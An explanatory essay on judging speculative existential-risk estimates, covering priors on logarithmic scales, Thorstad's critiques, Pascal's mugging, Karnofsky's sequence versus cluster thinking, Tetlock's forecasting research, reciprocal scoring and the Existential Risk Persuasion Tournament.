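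If the error always equals the claim, the corrected value peaks at about 1.2, when the claim is 2.4, and then falls toward 1 as the claim grows. On these assumptions, nobody could justify a very speculative project by claiming a larger benefit for it.

The result is very different on a logarithmic scale, where the analyst counts in factors of ten. A value of 1 becomes 0, 10 becomes 1, and 400 becomes 2.6. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of projects are between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the charity. If the estimate's typical error is also a factor of ten, the prior and the estimate get equal weight. Their average is 1.3, which converts back to a value of 20.

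| Claimed value | Corrected, ordinary scale | Corrected, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 1.002 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1.00001 | 320 |

The figures in the last column are medians. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, which is higher because of the small chance of a very large value. For the claim of 400, the mean is about 75. A larger error shrinks the claim further. If the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100, the median for the claim of 400 falls from 20 to 3.3.

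So an analyst's judgment of a huge claim depends on how good she thought projects could be before she saw it. Under the ordinary bell curve, a project 400 times as good as the charity is 399 standard deviations from the mean, which effectively rules it out in advance. On the logarithmic scale, about one project in 200 is that good. Published estimates for health programmes in poor countries vary by factors of hundreds, which favours the logarithmic scale, although some of that spread is estimation error. For existential risk, there are no measured results from which to estimate the spread.

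A logarithmic scale also cannot show zero or negative numbers, so an analyst who uses it has assumed that the project helps. If the project instead has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, close to the odds Karnofsky gave for effects on the long-term future, its expected value is 2% of what it would be if it were certain to help. The mean of 75 drops to 1.5. In this example, doubt about whether the project helps or harms shrinks the claim more than doubt about the size of the effect does.

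### How much future a reduction in risk buys

The philosopher David Thorstad objects instead to the value these models place on survival. He argued in *High risk, low reward* that surviving one catastrophe is worth much less if others are likely to follow. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he applied similar reasoning to published calculations.

One mistake he describes is confusing the risk in a single period with the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁸ to get a hundred million lives. Those 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries, so the multiplication works only if the action raises the chance of surviving all of them by 10⁻⁸. That is a demanding requirement, because to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would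 need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century.

Donors, however, usually have in mind a cut in the risk over the next few decades. If the risk in every century is 0.1%, surviving this century gains humanity about a thousand more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk then saves about 10,000 lives, not a hundred million. If the risk is 20% per century, the same cut saves 50.

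Another mistake on his list is ignoring *background risk*, the chance that something else ends humanity after the project has succeeded. Millett and Snyder-Beattie credit every averted extinction with a million more years. If humanity instead faced a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, surviving this one would gain six centuries on average, or 6 × 10¹² life-years with ten billion people alive. The costs per life-year would rise about 1,700-fold, and the lowest would go from 13 cents to about $210, twice the figure for GiveWell's top charities.

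Few people expect a one-in-six risk to last forever. Ord, who gave that figure for the next hundred years, thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and could reach safety afterwards. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has replied to Thorstad that even modest confidence in a long, safe future keeps the stakes very high. If surviving this century has even a 1% chance of leading to a million safe years, the expected gain is at least 10¹⁴ life-years, and the lowest cost estimate falls back to about $12.

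Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is more demanding than it looks. For humanity to have a life expectancy of a million years, the risk per century must soon fall from one in six to about 1 in 10,000 and stay there for thousands of centuries. The remaining disagreement is over whether the chance of a safe era is nearer 1% or one in a million, which a formula can't settle.

His objections don't apply to a model that counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley get their $646 billion by counting American deaths within a decade, and about 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already living. An analyst can use such a model to avoid the dispute over the distant future, but the estimated benefits will be far smaller.

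### Whether to use expected values at all

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk researchers apply expected-value methods where they work worst, to events with low and very uncertain probabilities. It is unclear how anyone could check Ord's one-in-six estimate, yet the press has repeated it widely, and a number looks scientific to people who don't know how he reached it. They also object that the answer depends on the analyst's values, and that numbers can make those values look objective. In the biosecurity model, for example, the choice of L changes the result 25,000-fold.

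Modelers can reply that a donor has to choose something, and that the choice depends on a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Because Neyman published his inputs, Dickens could find the weak ones in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a hunch. An estimate also doesn't always have to be accurate. Shulman and Thornley only need the cut in risk to exceed a threshold, and a reader who rejects their figure can see how far it would have to fall to change the conclusion. These replies answer the complaint about hidden values better than the one about false precision, since a reader may remember the $646 billion and forget the guess behind it.

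Cremer and Kemp also object that when analysts count all the people who might ever live, almost any imaginable threat to humanity can dominate the calculation, however unlikely it is. This objection would hold even if the analysts chose their numbers honestly. Philosophers call the willingness to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else *fanaticism*, and a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates it. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. If the man gives the story one chance in a trillion, the expected gain is a million happy days, so he should hand over the wallet if he wants to maximize expected value.

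The usual reply is that the main risks do not have tiny probabilities. If AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, people should act on it for the same reasons they insure a house. Cremer and Kemp answer that this sidesteps the problem, because it covers AI, if one trusts the estimates, but leaves open what to do about speculative threats with no such estimate. They concede that some philosophers have good arguments for accepting fanaticism. In the meantime, they suggest a plausibility threshold below which the field would spend no serious money or attention.

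A threshold for risks would not screen out every tiny probability, because a given donation may be almost certain not to prevent even a likely catastrophe. On Neyman's own figures, $85,000 had a two-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Acting on such a small chance need not be fanatical, because half a million independent contributions of that size would together have a substantial effect. But a threshold applied to each project separately would exclude many such contributions, and a threshold for whole risks would let the mask project through whether its chance of making the difference was one in a million or one in 100 million.

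## Cluster thinking and how it differs from a single model

A donor who doubts a cost-effectiveness model can avoid basing the decision on any single model, rather than trying to repair that one. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's 2014 essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which explains why GiveWell rated its options on several criteria and limited how much any one criterion could count.

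*Sequence thinking* means making a decision with a single model. A donor breaks the decision into questions, makes her best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which option each one supports, and weighing those conclusions against one another. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a crude observation, such as that similar plans have gone badly. A very uncertain perspective can get only a little weight, no matter how high the stakes it implies.

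### Rotavirus and space colonies

Karnofsky compares two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research meant to make it more likely that people eventually colonise space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For A, she uses the cost per child and the drop in the child's chance of dying. She halves the result because the evidence may be too optimistic, and halves it again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. For B, she has to guess how much the research raises the odds of colonisation and how many lives colonisation would be worth. She then cuts that estimate by 95% because it is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record.

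The cuts reduce A's estimate to a quarter of its original value and B's to 1/8,000, so B's estimate falls by a factor of 2,000 relative to A's. But so many people might one day live in space that B's original estimate can easily be more than 2,000 times A's. It is in Karnofsky's example, so the donor gives to B.

A cluster thinker does the same calculations. She counts A's good result heavily in its favour because it is unlikely to be badly wrong, and she gives B's better result only a little weight. A also has the better organisation, the experts' support and the better record, and she is fairly confident of all three, so she gives to A. She doesn't have to decide how likely or how valuable space colonisation is.

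Both donors use numbers and work from the same facts. The sequence thinker includes the experts' doubts in her calculation as a multiplier, which a large enough number can outweigh, whereas the cluster thinker treats those doubts as a separate judgment.

### Robustness and normality

Karnofsky limits the weight of each perspective by its *robustness*, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and better models, which is different from its precision. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a companion page to the essay, Karnofsky (2014) describes two ways of winning $100. One is a fair coin landing heads. The other is a business going public. He knows very little about the business, so he lowers his initial guess of 60% to 50% to be careful. Each has an expected value of $50. Nothing he could read would change his estimate for the coin, but an hour with the company's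 accounts might move his estimate for the business to 10% or 90%.

When a calculation is robust enough, sequence and cluster thinkers reach the same decision. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid for years can predict whether it will hit Earth this century without balancing her answer against conventional wisdom. But she would need other perspectives to judge whether a treaty on asteroid deflection would make the world safer.

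An argument with low robustness can still concern a likely event. Karnofsky doesn't want people to treat poorly understood dangers as improbable, and he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. He also trusts the rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, even without a precise estimate.

He also favours *regression to normality*, which means that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument must be before anyone acts on it. One way to apply this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives. Stockpiling vaccines easily meets this standard, but closing every virology laboratory would need a much better case.

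### The cap in numbers

Karnofsky gives no scoring rule, but we can turn his description into a procedure:

1. List the perspectives that bear on the choice.
2. Note which option each one supports, and how strongly.
3. Judge how robust each one is.
4. Use its robustness to set the most it can contribute, and cut any stronger claim down to that limit.
5. Add up the contributions for each option.

Suppose a funder is choosing between expanding sewage monitoring for new viruses and drafting rules for future space colonies. The numbers here are invented. Each factor of ten counts as one point, so a claim that one option is 100,000 times better starts at five points. But a perspective with low robustness can contribute at most one point, and one with medium robustness at most two.

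| Perspective | Option it supports | Claimed advantage | Points before the cap | Cap | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that counts future lives in space | Space rules | 100,000-fold | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert opinion | Sewage monitoring | 10-fold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Record of similar projects | Sewage monitoring | 10-fold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Quality of the team | Sewage monitoring | 3-fold | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

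A sequence thinker would multiply the factors. Those in favour of sewage monitoring multiply to 300 (10 × 10 × 3), which still leaves the space rules ahead by more than 300 to one. Under the cap, sewage monitoring scores 2.5 points to the space rules' 1.

The capped result would be the same whether the first estimate were tenfold or ten-billion-fold. Karnofsky accepts this, writing in GiveWell's essay that an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty should get no more weight than one putting the ratio at ten. Anyone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker has to make the argument more robust rather than the number bigger. If further research raised the first cap from one point to three, the space rules would win by 3 to 2.5.

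Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, suspected that enormous gaps between causes usually come from unequal treatment, where an analyst considers the largest possible gain from one cause but only the ordinary gain from another. The table does this by counting future lives for the space rules but not for the sewage monitoring, though preventing an extinction-level pandemic would save those lives too. Counting them for both might remove most of the 100,000-fold gap. Karnofsky replied that guesses about long-run effects vary so much that they could still outweigh everything else. Even then, a funder should make Shulman's check before applying a cap, because the cap would hide an unfair comparison without correcting it.

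### Deriving the cap from a formal model

Karnofsky's companion page tries to show that uncertain perspectives lose their influence under ordinary probability theory. Each model *i* gives an estimate, e_i, of an action's value. If someone improved the model and added whatever it lacks, the estimate would change to some unknown number f_i. Karnofsky describes f_i by a probability distribution with mean e_i and standard deviation u_i. The larger u_i is, the less robust the model. If the distributions are bell curves and their errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

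Σ(e_i / u_i²) / Σ(1 / u_i²)

This extends the earlier correction towards a prior to any number of models, so very uncertain ones again have little influence.

This property is weaker than a cap, because the influence of a model with a fixed u_i still grows in proportion to its estimate. Suppose one model gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a speculative model gives 100,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The combined value is 1.1. If the speculative estimate rises to 100 million with the same standard deviation, the combined value is 101. The formula limits extreme claims only when their uncertainty grows fast enough as the claims grow. Karnofsky thinks this is usually the case. His example is a charity that might save 10⁵⁰ lives, where his uncertainty about the true number covers nearly the whole range from zero upwards.

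Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, tested the formula on two confident models that disagree. One puts the value at 1,000, give or take 10, and the other at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is nearly nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second. Beckstead's first instinct was to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its model was to be right, which gives 5,500 if they are equally likely. Karnofsky defended the formula's answer because the lower estimate was much more certain. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is probably very wrong, and the sensible response is to re-examine both.

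How the models are combined largely determines how much an extreme estimate affects the result. Karnofsky gave an example with three models whose distributions have very long tails. One had a mean of about 156 billion, and the other two had means of about 2,500. He combined them by taking the geometric mean of the three distributions, so a value that is very improbable under any one model becomes improbable overall. The combined mean was about 5,300. If the three were instead rival theories, each with a one-third chance of being right, the mean would be about 52 billion.

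Karnofsky argued that in practice, perspectives usually overlap and are seldom mutually exclusive. That fits an expert's opinion of a project and a calculation about it, since both are imperfect estimates of the same quantity. It fits less well when people disagree about whether humanity can ever settle other stars, because only one view can be right. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance should still count half the value of the huge future that settlement would make possible.

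Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the page gave medians for what it seemed to present as expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published the means, which support him on one point. Making the speculative model much more optimistic and much more uncertain raised the combined mean only from 5,289 to 5,310, while a more robust model raised it to 11,674. He warned that the formalism might be "badly flawed" and told Cotton-Barratt it was very poorly suited to making actual decisions.

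### Testing the arguments

Karnofsky's first argument is that one badly wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, relied on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplied together, these give a chance of between 0.1% and 11%. If just one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the true chance would be at least 50,000 times lower. The mask project in the previous section had the same weakness. A cluster thinker loses less from such a mistake because only one of her verdicts comes from the chain.

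This is a good reason to distrust an optimistic chain, but it doesn't require a cap, because someone who knows that such chains tend to overstate a project's value could lower the estimate. Karnofsky answers that she would be guessing the size of the correction with the same fallible judgement that produced the estimate. He imagines a drunk man who has reasoned that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The man should refuse to act on any such argument, however large the supposed benefit, rather than try to work out while drunk how far to discount it.

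The cap also protects against fanaticism. Karnofsky would pay a dollar for a tiny but reliably estimated chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, but would refuse the stranger in Pascal's mugging. He also thinks a cap makes it harder to use a speculative later benefit to justify clear and immediate harm, as some violent political movements have done. He admits that this protection is incomplete, since fanatics may think their ideology is very robust.

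Robert Wiblin described a drawback of this protection. Suppose a donor believes that the solar system is all there is, gives a space charity full marks for potential impact, and still prefers another charity. If scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, the donor's choice stays the same because the space charity already had full marks. Karnofsky replied that this could be quite rational. Wiblin also conjectured that cluster thinking typically gives better results but does worse on average, because its failures occur where the stakes are highest.

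An invented example shows how that could happen. Out of ten speculative projects, nine achieve nothing and one achieves 1,000 units of good, while the safe alternative to each achieves 10. A donor who always takes the safe option is right nine times out of ten but achieves 100 units in total, while one who always takes the speculative option is usually wrong but achieves 1,000. Karnofsky rejected the conjecture because he thinks uncapped reasoning leads to choices that are plainly irrational, not just usually wrong. In the example, which donor does more good depends on whether the chance of a big success is really one in ten or more like one in ten thousand. GiveWell could learn that from past vaccination grants, but a funder of existential-risk projects can't learn it from past grants.

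Beckstead raised a related problem, which is that cluster thinking could let several minor but certain reasons, such as politeness and company policy, outweigh an uncertain fear of causing a nuclear meltdown, even though the fear should count for more. Karnofsky answered that robustness sets an upper limit on a perspective's weight and that importance still matters below the limit, so a moderately certain argument about a meltdown can outweigh politeness. This answer works for dangers supported by a decent argument. Highly speculative dangers would still be outweighed, and some people who work on existential risk think the most important dangers they work on are highly speculative.

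Karnofsky also expects most of a donation's impact to come through effects that nobody has thought of, and he thinks expert opinion and common-sense morality often predict whether those effects will be good or bad. If he is right, a funder who listens to both has some protection against crucial considerations she has missed. But his only evidence is his own impressions. He compares the situation to a stock market, where an amateur who thinks he has found a bargain should assume he is mistaken. But share prices are hard to beat because traders lose money when they are wrong. Nobody loses money in the same way by misjudging the risk of extinction, so there is less reason to trust the conventional estimate.

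### Foxes and hedgehogs

The main empirical evidence for cluster thinking comes from forecasting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, noticed that political experts explained away their failed predictions, for example by insisting that they had almost been right. He decided to keep score, although, according to the Long Now Foundation's account of one of his talks, "there are no control groups in history". His project ran for almost 20 years. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his book about the project, each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

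Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain events through a single theory, and foxes, who draw on many. The names come from an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material for defending their theory. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political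 Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock added that the media prefer confident pundits with a powerful story, who are on average worse forecasters than those who keep saying "on the other hand".

Karnofsky also cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. Groups often forecast better than individuals because some of their members' errors cancel out. Karnofsky notes that if one component of a forecasting program gave a result ten billion times larger than the rest, the programmer would look for a coding error.

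This is fair evidence that people who rely on one big theory predict politics badly. It is weaker evidence for the cap, because Tetlock didn't ask anyone to limit the weight of uncertain arguments, and the people he compared differ in many ways besides how they combine perspectives. Even the best foxes' predictions left 80% of the variance unexplained. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that formal statistical models beat both foxes and hedgehogs. A single explicit model can therefore predict better when there is enough data to fit it. The article adds that such models tend to "work well until they don't", and gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed in 1998.

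A forecasting score also differs from the value of a decision, because a mistake about an election in a small country counts much the same as a mistake about a world war. A method could therefore score very well and still fail on the question that mattered most, which is what Wiblin feared.

Applying the evidence to unprecedented events is harder still, because the experts were forecasting elections and economic growth, which had many precedents. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objects to people who claim Tetlock's support for almost any cautious habit of thought. The *outside view* originally meant looking up how often something happened in a class of similar past cases. Kokotajlo found people using the term for averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to a crowd, or dismissing an idea because it resembles science fiction.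 He thinks each of these is sometimes appropriate, but the evidence for counting past cases doesn't support them. He adds that Tetlock doesn't advise choosing weights by intuition and adding up the results, and that this isn't the lesson of the forecasting tournaments either.

Kokotajlo describes someone who claimed that people must rely on the outside view to understand how AGI will arrive, because nobody has seen it happen. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had arrived many times. One reader still found the broad distinction between inside and outside views useful, because some arguments rely on mechanisms and others on patterns. Kokotajlo's objection applies to much of cluster thinking about extinction. The claim that "similar projects usually fail" may come from counting real projects or from a feeling that the idea is odd, and only the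 count deserves the trust that forecasters have earned.

### The case for sequence thinking

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which relies on a single model, even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He thinks people should use models to explore a question and then cluster thinking to make the final choice.

A model is easier to criticise than a hunch, as Dickens's check of Neyman's estimate showed. Karnofsky found his own "outside views" hard to explain even to himself, because many came from experiences he couldn't easily put into words. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had been more useful for making its staff examine and debate their views than for ranking its top charities.

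Models also produce unconventional conclusions. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the benefits of letting more people work abroad and some long-term thinkers' views on which global catastrophes were most worrying. He saw them as naïve chains of logic and underestimated how much research had gone into them. Regression to normality therefore delayed his acceptance of existential risk as a cause. He thinks most people regress to normality far too much, but that his colleagues in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) often do it too little.

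He also believes that people who rely on models eventually learn more. They start with naïve questions about an unfamiliar subject but come to understand it deeply, whereas cluster thinkers start with reasonable opinions and improve less with study. Cluster thinking may be better at showing people what to investigate, though. Beckstead pointed out that a conflict between two perspectives often means there is something important to learn about one of them.

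Karnofsky therefore sometimes acts on a new idea before he believes it. He thinks such a bet is worthwhile if it helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't displace better bets. GiveWell began as a bet of this kind. Its early recommendations relied on estimates of the cost of saving a life that proved too optimistic, but supporting them helped GiveWell grow and improve its methods. An existential-risk funder could justify a small grant for a strange idea in the same way, if people can learn from the work whether the idea is wrong.

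Critics later urged GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already deals with most of the optimizer's curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically, and that it would check more routinely how sensitive its results are to them. This puts the caution inside the model, where readers can inspect each adjustment. It also gives up the separate verdicts of cluster thinking, which stop one large number from deciding everything, though estimates for charities with measured results are rarely as extreme as those for space colonies.

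### Where the weights come from

Small changes in how someone weights perspectives can change the answer, even when there is good data. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a critique of GiveWell's estimate of how much clean water reduces deaths. The critique averaged two models, one based on direct evidence and the other on indirect evidence. Depending on the weights, the estimated benefit could be about 50% lower than GiveWell's or about 40% higher. For one programme, the critique gave three-quarters of the weight to the indirect model, which had less variance, and arrived at a benefit about 20% lower. Readers could see those weights, whereas a funder who weighs perspectives in her head may not know what weights she is using.

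Hidden weights also make it hard to tell judgement from rationalisation. Helen Toner, another commenter on the essay, noted that a cluster thinker who loses one argument and produces another looks just like someone defending a fixed conclusion. Karnofsky agreed that the difference is often hard to see, and said that he makes the mistake in both directions. Beckstead worried that in his own reasoning, if he has ten arguments and a critic refutes one, he can say that nine remain. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever one is badly weakened.

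The other arguments may fail for the same reason as the first, because several perspectives can come from one source. Suppose a funder consults four people who have all read the same influential report, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The number of independent opinions to which *n* equally reliable opinions with correlation ρ are equivalent is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here that is 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, so the funder has the equivalent of little more than one independent source of evidence, not the four she thinks she has. After Colin Rust pointed out in the comments that the original formula assumed uncorrelated errors, Karnofsky added a link to Rust's version, which allows for correlation. To use it, the funder has to estimate how closely the errors are related, but for unprecedented risks she has no past errors to compare.

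Cluster thinking also has no rule for what counts as one perspective. Cotton-Barratt imagined having two models, A and B, and then noticing a slight variation on A. Adding the variation to the list shifts the result towards A, though nobody has learned much. In the table above, three slightly different estimates of the value of future lives would contribute one point each, and the space rules would win by 3 to 2.5. An advocate of sewage monitoring could tilt the result the other way by splitting expert opinion into biologists and economists. Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing A's weight among its variations, but someone still has to decide which perspectives are variations of one another.

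The cap also favours existing beliefs. Karnofsky concedes that regression to normality can lead people to conform to very bad beliefs. For existential risk, this bias tends towards underestimating the danger, because conventional views developed in a world where no such catastrophe had happened. A funder who gives separate weight to experts, officials and public opinion may be counting the same lack of experience three times.

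### Whether a partial win is worthless

In 2025 tlevin, a forum user who works on US AI policy at Coefficient Giving, used Karnofsky's distinction to explain a disagreement with people at an effective altruism conference. They kept objecting that a particular law or technical advance wouldn't matter without some other, harder achievement. tlevin thought the harder achievement might well never come, but could imagine ways the smaller one would matter a great deal without it. tlevin had argued earlier, in a thread of short posts begun in 2023 called *tlevin's Quick takes*, that effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later, but admitted to knowing little systematic evidence on the question.

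One person replied by asking why this should count against sequence thinking. Someone who sees how a law could help on its own can add that path to the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law making AI companies report accidents would lower existential risk by 2 percentage points if countries also signed a treaty, which has a 5% chance of happening. That path is worth 0.1 points. If the law would still lower the risk by 0.2 points without the treaty, the other path is worth 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19 points. A single model can include both paths, for a total of 0.29 points. Treating the treaty as indispensable would leave out about two-thirds of that value.

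The defence was that people who think in sequences tend to include too few paths in their models, and so mistake optional steps for necessary ones. The critic answered that this changed the definition of sequence thinking. Karnofsky had distinguished using one model from weighing several, and a missing path is a fault in a particular model. The mistake would count against sequence thinking only if sequence thinkers made it more often than other people. The critic suspected that the belief that they do rested mostly on impressions. A cluster thinker can also make the mistake if she assumes, in every perspective she weighs, that the law is useless without the treaty.

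## Forecasts as a substitute for feedback

A funder will never observe whether a law prevented extinction, but she can ask skilled forecasters how much they expect it to lower the risk. They can answer within weeks, before she spends any money. Since she would be using their judgement in place of the outcome, she needs some reason to trust it, which on ordinary questions is the forecasters' track record.

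Researchers often measure a track record with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an election win that then happened scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Over hundreds of questions, the scores separate skill from luck. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, identified its superforecasters this way.

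Stating forecasts as numbers also prevents misunderstandings. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly thought they meant the odds were good.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

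Suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction this year and Ben thinks it is 0.1%. If forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, and humanity survives, Ann scores 0.0025 and Ben scores 0.000001. If Ann also gave the winner of an election a 70% chance and Ben gave 60%, the gap between their scores on that question would be 28 times as large and would favour Ann. If humanity dies out, Ben's score is terrible, but nobody is left to calculate it. A forecaster who wants a prize therefore does best to put the chance of extinction at zero whatever she believes, because she can collect the prize only if humanity survives.

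Nobody can score a forecast of a policy's effect on the risk either, because nobody can observe the counterfactual.

Forecasters with good records on other questions can still disagree widely about catastrophic risks. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference. No bomb fell, but that outcome was almost certain under every estimate, so it provides little evidence about which was most accurate.

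### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful answers to such questions. An organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to look for the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

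People could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once the other two have settled on a number, nobody gains by departing from it. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always does the serious work, they can win only by giving the careful answer. The method therefore needs forecasters with reputations for rigour.

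The paper also gives a more general model. Each forecaster does an amount of work, *e*, and obtains an estimate of the true value, θ. The estimate has a random error that shrinks as she works harder. She then submits a forecast, *f*, and her payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average forecast of the others, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her work. Her own estimate is her best guess at θ. It is also her best guess at f̄, because the others are trying to estimate the same thing. She therefore does best by submitting it, and a larger prize gives her more reason to improve it.

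This works only if the forecasters' errors are independent and centred on the truth. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, anyone who notices the mistake will lose money by correcting it, because the other team's median will still reflect the mistake. Karger and colleagues discuss the related case of a forecaster who has read an obscure article that the other team may have missed, and they recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less when most forecasters have heard an argument and wrongly rejected it.

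Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the most accurate forecasters won $100. In another, the prizes went to those whose predictions came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, winners were chosen at random.

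The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy and −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel. It was −0.34 for the control group and −0.87 for the superforecasters themselves. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better. So trying to predict a skilled panel motivated people about as well as trying to predict the facts. But the answers were due within a month and public data was plentiful, so the panel was unlikely to be badly wrong, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when it is.

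The researchers then tried the method on a real policy problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies, including two bundles. The teams did not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. The top-ranked policy was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order, which was forecast to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

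Later studies agreed with some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, although the orders they examined were mostly less strict. The forecasters' combined estimates of total deaths were too low. They expected 280,000 in 2020, when there were about 379,000, and 110,000 in 2021, when there were 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right despite this error, but the error shows that people can agree and still be far from the truth. Both teams had read the same epidemiological models, and each was paid to match the other.

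### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and Karger work, held a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the exercise involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team read another team's arguments.

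The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The two groups were closer on nuclear war. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100, and nuclear experts gave 8%.

Few people changed their minds, even after months of debate and with money offered for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a later structured debate about AI between concerned and sceptical forecasters, who remained roughly 20 percentage points apart. Results settle such disagreements when questions resolve quickly, but these participants had only arguments, and each side had probably heard most of the other's already.

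The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-range. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and may have beaten the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

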